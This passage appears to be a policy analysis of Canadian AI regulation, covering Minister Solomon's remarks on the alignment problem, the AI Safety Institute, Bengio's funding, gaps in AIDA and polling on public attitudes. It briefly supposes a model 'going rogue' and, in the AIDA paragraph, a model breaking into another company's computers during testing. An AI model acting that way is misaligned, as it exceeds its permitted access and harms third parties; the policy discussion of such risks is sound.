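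The financial model is awkward for the government's position because it relies on national law. Members of the Financial Stability Board agree on standards, but the board cannot bind them, so each country applies the standards through its own banking law and regulator. If a similar board for technology agreed that developers should report serious incidents, Canada would have no statute to require it. Canada could pass one then, and waiting would keep its rules in line with other countries' rules. But an agreement could take years, and the standards would take effect late for Canadian developers.

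At home, Solomon called the "alignment problem" a real concern, describing it as the risk that a system "goes rogue and does something else". The legislation he then cited would let people delete their data, take down deepfakes and stop surveillance pricing, but it would not affect whether a model follows instructions. He also mentioned the new digital regulator, which he had promised in September would have "teeth", as Nichols (2026) reported in *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”*. The regulator's enforcement powers cover breaches of C-34 and C-36, but neither bill sets safety requirements for frontier models as such.

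The rest of his answer was more relevant. The Canadian AI Safety Institute works on model testing and incident reporting, and it has partnered with Britain to track alignment problems. But no Canadian law requires developers to report incidents to the institute. The $150 million is for Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal AI pioneer, who believes he can design an AI that is incapable of going rogue. (Jäger says the money comes from Canada and Germany, while The Canadian Press attributes it to Canada.) If Bengio succeeds, the benefits could be enormous, but other developers would not have to adopt his design.

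Reviving AIDA would not solve this problem either. Even the 2023 version had no higher tier for the most capable models, and its duties did not cover research and development. If a model broke into another company's computers while its developer was still testing it, those duties might not yet have applied. Regulating frontier models would therefore require a new law, probably a short one aimed at a few companies, with duties that start during development. Such a law would fit Solomon's preference for targeted legislation better than AIDA did.

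### What the public wants

Polls show that Canadians are uneasy about AI. Attard-Frost cited an Ipsos survey from June 2026 in which 67% of Canadians said AI made them nervous and 26% said it excited them. Attard-Frost also cited a 2025 study in which 75% expected the government to regulate AI. An earlier poll put support for regulation at 85%, according to Global News' *Canadian governments should regulate AI, 85% of Canadians say*. Strickland's (2026) *Majority of Canadians Asked in Recent Survey Skeptical of Artificial Intelligence* reported that in July a majority told the pollster Angus Reid they were "deeply skeptical" of AI's long-term impact. LeBrun's (2026) *Federal Budget Announces Billions to Boost AI and Build Data Centres* reported that by November Canadians were naming AI as one of the greatest threats to the country.

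The government tends to treat this as a lack of trust that AI literacy can partly fix. Danica Pawlick-Potts, a researcher at York University, objected in The Walrus that people who understand AI should also be free to refuse it. Neither AIDA nor C-36 would let a customer require a company to make a decision without AI.

Solomon and his critics can both cite these polls as support, because a question about whether governments should regulate AI doesn't show what kind of regulation people want. Someone who favours regulation may have in mind a general act, a ban on surveillance pricing, or safer chatbots for children.
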